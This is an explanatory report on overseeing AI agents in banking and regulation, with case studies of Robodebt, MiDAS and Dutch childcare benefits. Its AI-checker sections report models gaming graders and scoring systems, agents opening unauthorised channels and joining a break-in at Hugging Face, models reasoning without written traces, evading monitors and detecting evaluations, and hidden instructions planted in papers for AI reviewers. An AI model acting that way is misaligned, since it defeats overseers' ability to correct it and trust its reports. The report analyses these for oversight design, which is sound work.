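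Disagreeing with the AI also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Public agencies often require extra effort from reviewers who disagree. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a system that recommends decisions on benefits. A caseworker who departs from its recommendation may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to inspect, while one who agrees can move on to the next file. An agency could make the effort more equal by also requiring reasons for a random share of agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, as it might if managers count cases per hour.

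### Ten thousand closed alerts

In all these experiments, reviewers looked at every case. A bank that lets an AI agent close alerts will usually recheck only a sample, and then the arithmetic of sampling matters more than the reviewers' psychology. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

If a bank's AI agent closes 10,000 alerts and gets 2% of them wrong, 200 suspicious customers go unreported. Staff who recheck a random 5%, or 500 alerts, will see about 10 of the mistakes. If they catch half of those, the bank finds about 5 of the 200.

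Training reviewers to catch 80% of the mistakes they see, rather than half, would hardly change this, because they would find 8 mistakes instead of 5. Choosing better which alerts to review helps much more. Suppose the bank can identify the riskiest 1,000 alerts, perhaps because they involve large sums or customers it has reported before, and these contain 120 of the 200 mistakes.

| What staff recheck | Mistakes among them | Mistakes found |
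|---|---|---|
| 500 alerts at random | 10 | 5 |
| 500 at random, by staff who catch 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 500 of the riskiest 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 400 of the riskiest 1,000 and 100 of the rest | about 49 | about 24 |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 100 |

Targeting finds six times as many mistakes for the same work, but if staff check only the targeted alerts, they will miss the 80 mistakes among the other 9,000. The mixed approach finds about six fewer mistakes than targeting alone, but it also checks some of those 9,000 alerts. The bank should also measure risk using something other than the agent, since an agent that failed to see why a customer was suspicious will probably rate that customer as safe.

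Random checks are better at finding faults that repeat. If 120 of the 200 mistakes had one cause, such as the agent accepting any invoice as proof of where cash came from, the original random check would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The bank could then search all 10,000 closures for the same fault. If a cause produced only eight mistakes, the check would have about an 18% chance of catching any of them.

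Managers can also use the sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but the estimate will be too low if reviewers miss mistakes. Five mistakes in 500 looks like an error rate of 1%, half the true figure. To correct for this, the bank can plant cases with known answers and measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage to test whether screeners notice.

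Suppose the bank slips 50 wrongly closed alerts from past investigations into the 500, and staff catch 25 of them. That suggests staff catch roughly half of all mistakes (the true figure is probably between 37% and 63%), so the five real mistakes they found imply about ten in the sample and 200 overall. Even if the catch rate were exactly half, finding five would be consistent with an overall total of about 65 to 470 mistakes. The bank would have to check more alerts to narrow that range.

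Planting errors for reviewers to find uncovers few extra real mistakes, but it shows managers how well their review works and may keep reviewers alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about checking AI's legal research. Those who had met invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never met one. Being caught out may have made them careful, or careful students may notice more invented citations. In a separate experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been told that the AI made mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who had not been told. Giving a warning takes little effort, but noticing that an AI makes mistakes is easier than catching a particular one.

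Planted cases could also give misleading results. Reviewers who learn that one file in ten is a test will look harder than they would if only one in fifty contained a mistake, so the measured catch rate may be too high. The old cases also test only whether reviewers recognise kinds of laundering that have already been uncovered.

### Losing the skill

Reviewers who now catch half of AI mistakes may catch fewer over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, argues that people stay able to check a task by doing it, and that AI takes this practice away. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The article doesn't measure this loss, but it cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation misled them, even though the information they needed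 was in front of them. Those pilots still had their skills, so the studies are evidence of automation bias rather than skill loss.

Medicine has produced one of the few direct measurements of whether people lose skill after working with AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in a Lancet journal on four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months in experienced doctors who were still doing the examinations themselves, and people who only approve finished work get even less practice.

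Evidence from compliance and audit is thinner. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed people at audit firms, which expect to limit the risk by controlling where staff use AI and by training junior auditors, but interviews cannot show whether that works. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes a more informative experiment, although it tested data analysis in general and not AI. Some auditors built their own test for signs of fraud, and others were given one by a colleague. When the results contained a warning sign, 54% of the first group asked for more work, against 26% of the second. The second group did worse because they had never gone through the reasoning that would have made the warning stand out, not because they had lost any skill. An analyst who reviews an agent's investigation is in much the same position.

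Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In the Colorado trial, two officials said the AI often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used the AI. That is good for claimants, but an agency that relied on the tool might never teach those officials to draft as well without it, and in ten years it would be choosing its senior reviewers from people like them.

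The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly by hand. A bank could combine this with its sampling. For the 500 alerts it rechecks, analysts would investigate from scratch without seeing the agent's conclusion, then compare answers. This would keep them in practice while also checking the agent. It would take longer than reading summaries. If agents halve research time, as FNBO says, each check might take twice as long as one done with the agent's help.

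### Who answers for the whole process

Alexander (2026) reported in May, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, doubted the value of having people check individual outputs of generative AI. They would prefer that firms make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI. In June the Financial Stability Board began consulting on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers adopting AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

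Other regulators still put more weight on the people doing the work. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to make sure bankers adequately oversee what AI does, including repetitive back-office tasks. The two positions are compatible, since a manager who is accountable for a process may decide that it needs reviewers. They differ over whether an examiner should ask for proof that a person checked the work or proof that the process works.

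The evidence better supports holding executives responsible for the whole process. An analyst who rechecks 20 summaries an hour can do little about an agent's faults, but the executive who chose the agent, set the workload and decided how many alerts to sample can do a lot. Green would also blame the people who make those choices. But Green wants evidence and public approval before an agency uses a system, whereas executives may be held accountable only after the damage is done.

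What an accountable executive has to understand is less clear. Several participants at meetings the Bank of England (2026) held with firms in February thought the traditional emphasis on knowing how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable for complex AI. They also said that AI agents make the idea of a human in the loop harder to apply. British rules already make named senior managers answerable for parts of a financial firm, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard believes those rules do not fully cover what happens when an autonomous AI tool behaves unreasonably.

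Executives have long answered for systems they could not explain. The head of a bank's payments division probably can't read the code that moves the money, but can see every evening whether the accounts balance. Holding that executive accountable works because mistakes show up quickly and somebody complains about them. When an AI agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, the accounts still balance and nobody complains. An executive who neither understands the agent nor measures its errors will take the blame only if a scandal breaks, and may have left the bank by then.

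An executive can reasonably answer for an AI agent that handles alerts without knowing how it works inside, provided they know its error rate, know how many of its mistakes reviewers miss, and have the authority to switch it off. A proposal in The Parliament Magazine would have European law require tests of the human oversight itself. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm even after several rounds with it. A bank that tested its own oversight could also show an examiner the results, which would be better evidence than a log of approvals.

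A regulator imposing a penalty cannot rely on error rates instead of understanding the decision, because there are no known correct answers to test against and an official may have to defend the reasons in court.

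## Whether AI can be trusted to check companies and other AI

If analysts miss half of an agent's mistakes, a bank or regulator may decide to have a second AI system check the first. AI developers already do this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one advanced agent watch another. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models before their release.)

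An AI checker can fail in three ways. Suppose it reviews the shopkeeper's cash deposits and wrongly closes the alert. It may have made a mistake, such as overlooking one of the four deposits. The shopkeeper may have fooled it with a forged invoice. Or it may have closed the alert because its training rewarded closing alerts, whatever the deposits looked like. A bank that finds the error can't easily tell which of these happened, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better model will probably overlook fewer deposits, but it won't necessarily detect a good forgery. If its training rewarded the wrong thing, it may only become better at getting the reward.

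### How often AI checkers are wrong

Few researchers have tested AI on realistic compliance work, and most published scores are for models that are now more than a year old. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Lane and other researchers had a language model invent AI systems and write 120 excerpts from the kind of technical documentation a company would produce to show that it obeys the EU's AI Act. Legal experts rated how well each system complied, and the researchers then had various models do the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its ratings closely tracked the experts'.

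Auditing real accounts was much harder. *FinAuditing* (2025) gave 13 models about 1,100 problems based on American companies' financial filings. The models had to judge whether the filings used the right accounting categories, related them correctly and got the numbers right. The problems averaged more than 33,000 tokens (pieces of words). Accuracy fell by as much as 60 to 90% when a model had to reason across several linked documents. Current models would almost certainly do better, but an auditor still has to notice when a figure on one page conflicts with a definition on another, whereas a short excerpt contains everything needed to judge it.

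*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools on more than 200 questions. Those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they looked up real cases before answering. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a clerk has to read the case instead of just searching for its name.

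The best recent figures come from software security, where AI audits code. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in widely used software, Anthropic reported on 1,752 flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had rated as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. A bank examiner with that record would be useful for finding problems but unfit to set penalties, because it would too often overstate how serious the problems were.

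These figures cover only what the model flagged. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law would cap errors at 1% of harmless cases and 1% of guilty ones, but a list of flags isn't enough to calculate either rate. Calculating the error rate for guilty cases would require knowing how many serious flaws the model missed.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A checker that doesn't know something does less harm if it admits this and passes the case to a person. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for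 Gemini 4 Argon.

The difference matters in routine work. Suppose a bank's agent is asked 1,000 questions about customers and does not know the answer to 100 of them. If it made up an answer 59% of the time in those cases, it would put 59 invented answers into the files and refer 41 questions to staff. At 4%, it would invent four and refer 96. The lower rate creates more work for staff, so a bank that judged agents by time saved would prefer the agent with the higher rate.

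More capable models do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the accuracy of its factual answers, and Carbon guesses more than Argon despite a much higher overall score. The test has models answer questions on a broad range of topics from memory, so an agent that can read the customer's file should need to guess less often. But files can be incomplete, so a bank should test what its agent does when a crucial page is missing.

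Marino and Lane worry that missing information could cause errors even when a checker reasons perfectly. Their proposed Inspector would need up-to-date information on every part of an AI system that the law covers. If nobody supplied the fact that showed a breach, the Inspector would pass the system as compliant, which they consider the worse kind of error.

Regulators can test for some errors without knowing the right answer. Artificial Analysis runs a test that checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the tester reorders the options, rewords them, or negates the question. A regulator could ask an agent whether a bank's conduct deserves a penalty, and separately whether it is acceptable to impose none. An agent that answered yes to both would be unfit to advise on penalties. An agent that answered consistently might still be wrong.

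### Writing for the machine reader

Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the model. The companies in *AIReg-Bench* were fictional, so they had no lawyers working out what wording would get a favorable assessment.

Real companies adapt the wording of their filings to machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used automated downloads of American companies' filings to estimate which companies had many machine readers. In 2011, two finance scholars had published a list of words that sound negative in a financial report, and investors built it into their software. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words, relative to negative words found only in an older, general dictionary. They did so because they had learned which words counted against them, not because their businesses had improved.

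Language models are harder to sway by changing a document's vocabulary, but they can respond to text that a human reader would ignore or never see. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, and may follow part of the document as if it were an instruction.

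Developers have made progress against attacks that hide instructions in documents. Google reported that such attacks never succeeded in its tests of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A regulator could also remove anything a human reader can't see from a filing before its AI processes it, and punish any firm that hid instructions there. A licensed bank would be foolish to try this, but a money launderer who sends the bank a doctored invoice has less to lose.

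Polished, selective writing is a harder problem because every statement in it can be true. A bank could truthfully report that it reviewed 10,000 alerts and leave out that its agent spent two seconds on each. No filter would remove that sentence, and a regulator's AI might rate it highly for being clear and specific.

### Checkers that share a model

If a firm writes its filings with the same AI model that the regulator uses to check them, the model may favour those filings even if the firm hasn't learned what it favours. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models to score summaries of news articles. The models gave their own summaries higher scores than other summaries that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also favoured it more.

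An AI model's preference for its own writing can affect who gets selected. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated recruitment in 24 occupations. Applicants who had the screening model write their CV were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If the same bias applied to regulatory filings, a small broker who described its controls in its own words would look worse than a competitor with identical controls that used the regulator's model to write its filing. Regulators could reduce the bias by collecting facts such as dates, amounts and staff numbers in fixed fields, which leave less room for style.

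When one AI checks another, shared blind spots are more dangerous than shared tastes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when different companies had built them.

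*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

A second check, whether by AI or an analyst, adds little if the same forged invoices fool both checkers. If a bank and its regulator each use an AI agent to detect money laundering, testing the agents separately would not reveal this problem, because each could catch 90% of launderers while missing the same ones. The regulator would have to run both agents on the same past cases and count the launderers both missed.

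A regulator would therefore be sensible to use a different AI supplier from the banks, as the Mills Review's warning about shared models might suggest, but this may protect it less as the leading models converge. Checking different evidence should help more. If the bank's agent accepted an invoice for shop fittings, the regulator's agent could look for the payment in the fitter's own account at another bank, so a forger would have to fake the payment record as well as the invoice.

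### Models that learn to please the grader

Errors and forgeries are problems even for a checker that is trying to do its job, but a checker may also have learned to do something else. Training that reinforces whatever an automated grader scores well could produce a model that does good work, or one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work.

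*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model is following what its grader rewards or what its developer values. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed this. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. If the model ignored its grader, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing would have no reason to break the promise more often than the other copy.

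The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. They trained one copy of each version to believe that the grader rewarded finishing, and another to believe that it rewarded honesty. With an early version, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so whether the late model kept its promise depended largely on which behavior it expected to be rewarded.

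The experiment used versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, not the o3 that the public used. The trend towards siding with the grader appeared on only some coding and alignment tasks. But the researchers found the same tendency in trivial choices, such as which of two equivalent coding styles to use. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

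Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes monitors that watch a model in use, so an alert-closing agent's graders include the analysts who recheck its work. If analysts pick cases at random after the agent has finished, it cannot put more effort into the cases they will see, but it can still tailor its work to what they reward. An analyst with three minutes per case will tend to approve a closure with tidy, well-sourced reasons, so an agent that adapted to such reviews would get better at writing reasons, whether or not it got better at recognising launderers. Planted cases with known answers are a better test because the agent cannot pass them by writing well.

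OpenAI's agents gave an example of this problem in July, when about 1,200 of them took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which found that the attack probably grew out of the agents' efforts to game their scoring system. According to OpenAI, the agents had opened unauthorised channels in May, two months before the company noticed. This happened during a test run by one of the world's leading AI companies, and few banks or regulators would watch their agents as closely.

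### Monitoring is getting harder

If a checker's aims might be wrong, someone has to watch what it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, output and other evidence. Some of the most useful evidence has been the reasoning a model writes before it acts. For example, an investigator might find "the reviewer only looks at the summary" in an agent's written reasoning, which the finished file would not show.

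*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) warned, based on 25 expert interviews, that AI would become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December the institute had tests to compare with that forecast, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

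In a test of how much models can work out without writing anything down, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes. Most decisions on a money-laundering alert probably need less than 40 minutes' thought, so an agent could reach its decision without leaving any record of its reasoning, then write an explanation that an examiner would find reasonable.

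Recent models are also better than earlier ones at evading monitors when researchers instruct them to. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

Testing a model before use has also become less reliable. AISI reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That doesn't prove it would have behaved worse if it hadn't considered this. But if a bank tests an agent by planting old cases among its live ones, it should make them look current by using recent dates and ordinary formatting. Otherwise, the bank may learn only how the agent handles tests.

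Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to examine it, because that undermines accountability. A regulator buying an agent could apply this by choosing a somewhat weaker model that reasons in writing. The regulator would catch fewer breaches but have a better chance of finding out why the agent missed the others.

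### Proofs that need no trust in their author

The argument so far applies when people have to trust the AI checker's output. Sometimes they can verify it themselves, and then it matters much less whether the AI was careless or misaligned.

The clearest case is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, working with a company called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

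The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether they crash. This kind of testing finds many bugs but can't show that none remain, because even a 100-byte file can take about 10²⁴¹ different forms, too many for any computer to try. A proof covers every input at once because it is based on what the program's instructions do. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each small logical step in the proof follows from the last.

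Smith (2026) is titled *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody will read these proofs, and nobody has to, because the proof checker would have rejected any proof in which Claude had made a mistake or tried to deceive its users with a false step. The checker needs no judgement and can be a far simpler program than Claude, so experts can examine it thoroughly once and then use it on any number of proofs.

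People still have to read the statement that Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. It applies to 239 specified starting points in the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a particular kind of computer. It rules out crashes and memory errors, but a library could still calculate someone's tax wrongly without violating anything Claude proved.

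A related project shows how much proofs about software depend on the mathematical model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy the standard program for running Python code into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the copy differed from the original, a proof about the copy might not apply to the original. So before proving anything about a function, the agents tested its copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent then reviewed the work. The proofs led to 418 bug reports. But the evidence that the copy matches the original still comes from testing and review, which can both miss differences.

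### Why nobody can prove that a filing is honest

A proof checker accepts only exact statements; as Andrews and Zhang put it, "You can't leave anything vague". To prove that a bank's filing was honest, someone would first have to define honesty in terms a computer can test, and that definition would leave out most of what the word means. The claims below are all about the shopkeeper's bank, ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

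| Claim | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The total in the report equals the sum of the deposits listed | Any program that can add |
| The monitoring software flags every set of deposits that matches its filters | A formal proof about the software |
| The bank's ledger lists every deposit | Records that the bank did not write, or a count of the cash |
| The shopkeeper had an innocent reason for the deposits | Evidence about the shop, and someone's judgement |
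| The bank left out nothing that it knew to be important | Witnesses, internal messages or an investigation |

The second claim would be well worth proving. TD Bank's failures to report transactions might have been discovered earlier if someone could have shown exactly which transactions its monitoring covered. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. If an employee deletes a deposit from the ledger, even fully verified software will process the remaining deposits correctly without detecting that one is missing.

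Engineers can make a ledger match more closely what actually happened. A bank could put a tamper-evident seal on each entry when it is made, so that nobody could delete one later without leaving a trace, though the seal would not show that the cashier had entered the right amount.

Even complete records would not be enough to verify the last two claims. Whether four deposits of $9,000 are suspicious depends on what is normal for that sort of shop, and the FFIEC calls the decision to file a report inherently subjective. Whether a filing is honest depends on what people at the bank knew, because an incorrect filing may be an innocent mistake and an accurate one may still be meant to mislead.

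Banks and regulators can still make more of an agent's work checkable. They could require an agent to link every figure in a case summary to a line in the original records, and have an ordinary program check that the two match. That would catch invented deposits with almost no extra work, whichever model wrote the summary. Reviewers could then spend their time on what the program cannot judge, such as whether the agent ignored a relevant record or accepted a weak excuse.

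## Whether institutions can take delegated work back

However carefully people check an AI agent's work, some mistakes will get through. An institution can limit the damage if it can stop the agent, correct its past decisions and do the work some other way. Otherwise, one mistake may last for years. Stopping the agent can be easier than correcting its decisions or replacing it. In August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting a computer decide who had committed fraud, but it took two more years to recheck the cases and didn't retire the software until November 2026.

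Official inquiries, audits and court records document that case and two others, in Australia and the Netherlands. All three agencies used much simpler software than today's AI, and officials caused much of the harm themselves by choosing unfair rules and ignoring advice.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Each year, compliance officers used to examine about 20,000 files in which tax and benefit records disagreed, according to the inquiry report excerpted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They spoke to the person, read the file and could make employers supply payslips.

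In 2015 the Department of Human Services began replacing these checks with the scheme now called Robodebt. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging treats the student as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and so produces a debt they do not owe.

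The department now acted on the tax data even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it, according to the passages quoted by Self-Employed Australia. People had to disprove the debt with old payslips and bank statements. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that for some periods the letters did not give a phone number. At the peak in 2017, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had once examined in a year.

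Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. Reuters (2025) reported that the official inquiry, a Royal Commission, found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. Tribunals later ruled against averaging many times, and several oversight bodies looked into the scheme, but it continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

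The government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million, according to The Conversation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The scheme was meant to save money, but the Royal Commission calculated that it had cost the government a net A$565 million, excluding the second settlement, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

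### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it was failing to detect overpayments. The agency commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013, to find fraud and collect the overpaid money.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". If an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't respond within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS treated this as deliberate fraud. It could also find claimants guilty if they responded but ticked certain boxes, even if they wrote that they had made an honest mistake. MiDAS could then seize their tax refunds and garnish their wages without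 anyone at the agency looking at the case.

Patti Jo Cahoo says she never saw the questionnaire, which the agency posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended. The agency demanded $34,475 from her, including a $28,380 penalty.

CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review each one. The agency instead let MiDAS decide alone. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud, and to average a claimant's earnings when it had no better information.

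In 2017 the agency finished rechecking 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed 85% of those the computer had made alone (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). An earlier partial review had found 93% to be wrong. Most of the reversed cases were unintentional overpayments. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

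The agency reversed 44% of the cases that an investigator had handled. This is about half the rate for the computer alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It is still a bad record, and one reason is that staff applied the same rules as the software. Averaging wages over a quarter, which is essentially Robodebt's mistake, accounted for 72% of the reversals partway through the review of cases involving staff, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

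The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings after staff told her that the system was accusing people too often, according to the federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The record does not show exactly when he gave it. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a problem with the data more than a year before they acted.

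The agency refunded $20.8 million. In February 2019 it was still trying to reach about 500 people who were owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement of a lawsuit over the wider damage, but only about 3,000 people shared it. Michigan's Supreme Court had excluded everyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015.

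### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that foreign nationality raised a family's score and that officials were not told why an application had scored high. The model was only part of the scandal. Many other parents came under suspicion because they used a childcare agency that officials were investigating.

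Officials made the decisions that ruined people. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents before looking at individual cases, and reclaimed a full year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the costs. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

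Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a March 2017 memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the same case in August 2017. A lawyer for the parents, two journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure until a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

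The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. In 2025 it was still working through claims for further losses, and the minister in charge was Sandra Palmen.

### What carries over to AI

| Case | First known warning | Practice ended | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014 | November 2019 | Due to continue until at least mid-2028 |
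| MiDAS | By mid-2014 | August 2015 | Settlement approved in January 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | March 2017 | October 2019 | Unfinished in 2025 |

An AI agent could avoid these mistakes. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as a set of business rules that could perform only defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A current model could read a payslip, notice that a student had worked for only half the year and ask about it. But if officials told it to average incomes and treat a failure to reply as evidence of a debt, it would probably do so, and its letters would be more convincing than Robodebt's.

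All three agencies made people prove their innocence, which shifted work from the agency to the people it accused. An agency that must prove each debt can raise only as many as its staff can investigate. If citizens must disprove the debts instead, the number of accusations is limited by little more than the cost of postage. AI could reduce the agency's work further. It could also help people respond, but only if they know they have been accused. Cahoo apparently didn't know about the accusation.

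The warnings came from people who worked on the cases or knew the law, and their superiors discounted them. CSG treated the Michigan staff's reluctance to accuse claimants as a fault to correct, but the staff may have seen that many overpayments were honest mistakes. If AI agents do all the work, there will be no staff to show that reluctance, which is one reason to keep people in institutions.

Mistakes by AI agents may also be harder to undo. Averaging was a single rule, so the agencies could search their files for everyone it had affected. An agent that weighs each case separately may be wrong for a different reason each time. An agency would then have to reopen every file and could not rely on the same agent to do it.

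### What makes reversal hard

The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of people who can do the work, because an agency that lets its experienced staff go cannot count on replacing them quickly. Robodebt caused so many calls and complaints that the department had to hire short-term staff without the necessary expertise. Michigan's agency more than quintupled its workforce during the pandemic. Auditors later found that it had hired 47 people with felony convictions, some of them for financial crimes, the Iron Mountain Daily News (2022) reported.

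Suppose a bank's agent closes 50,000 alerts a year, and an analyst working without it can handle 10 a day, or 2,200 a year. The bank would need 23 analysts to take the work back. If it has kept six, they could handle about 13,000 a year, and the other 37,000 would go unreviewed. Rechecking two years of the agent's closures, if the bank had to do that too, would take another 45 years of one analyst's time. But six analysts might be enough if the bank could identify the 13,000 riskiest alerts and leave the rest to simple filters.

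Even 23 analysts would struggle if they could not follow the rules. Staff in Michigan could apply the MiDAS rules by hand because the agency had written them itself, as "logic trees" that led step by step to a decision. If the rules grow as complicated as Ohm fears, or if the agent weighs hundreds of signals that nobody has written down, the bank would have no manual procedure to go back to and would have to invent one during the crisis that made it switch the agent off.

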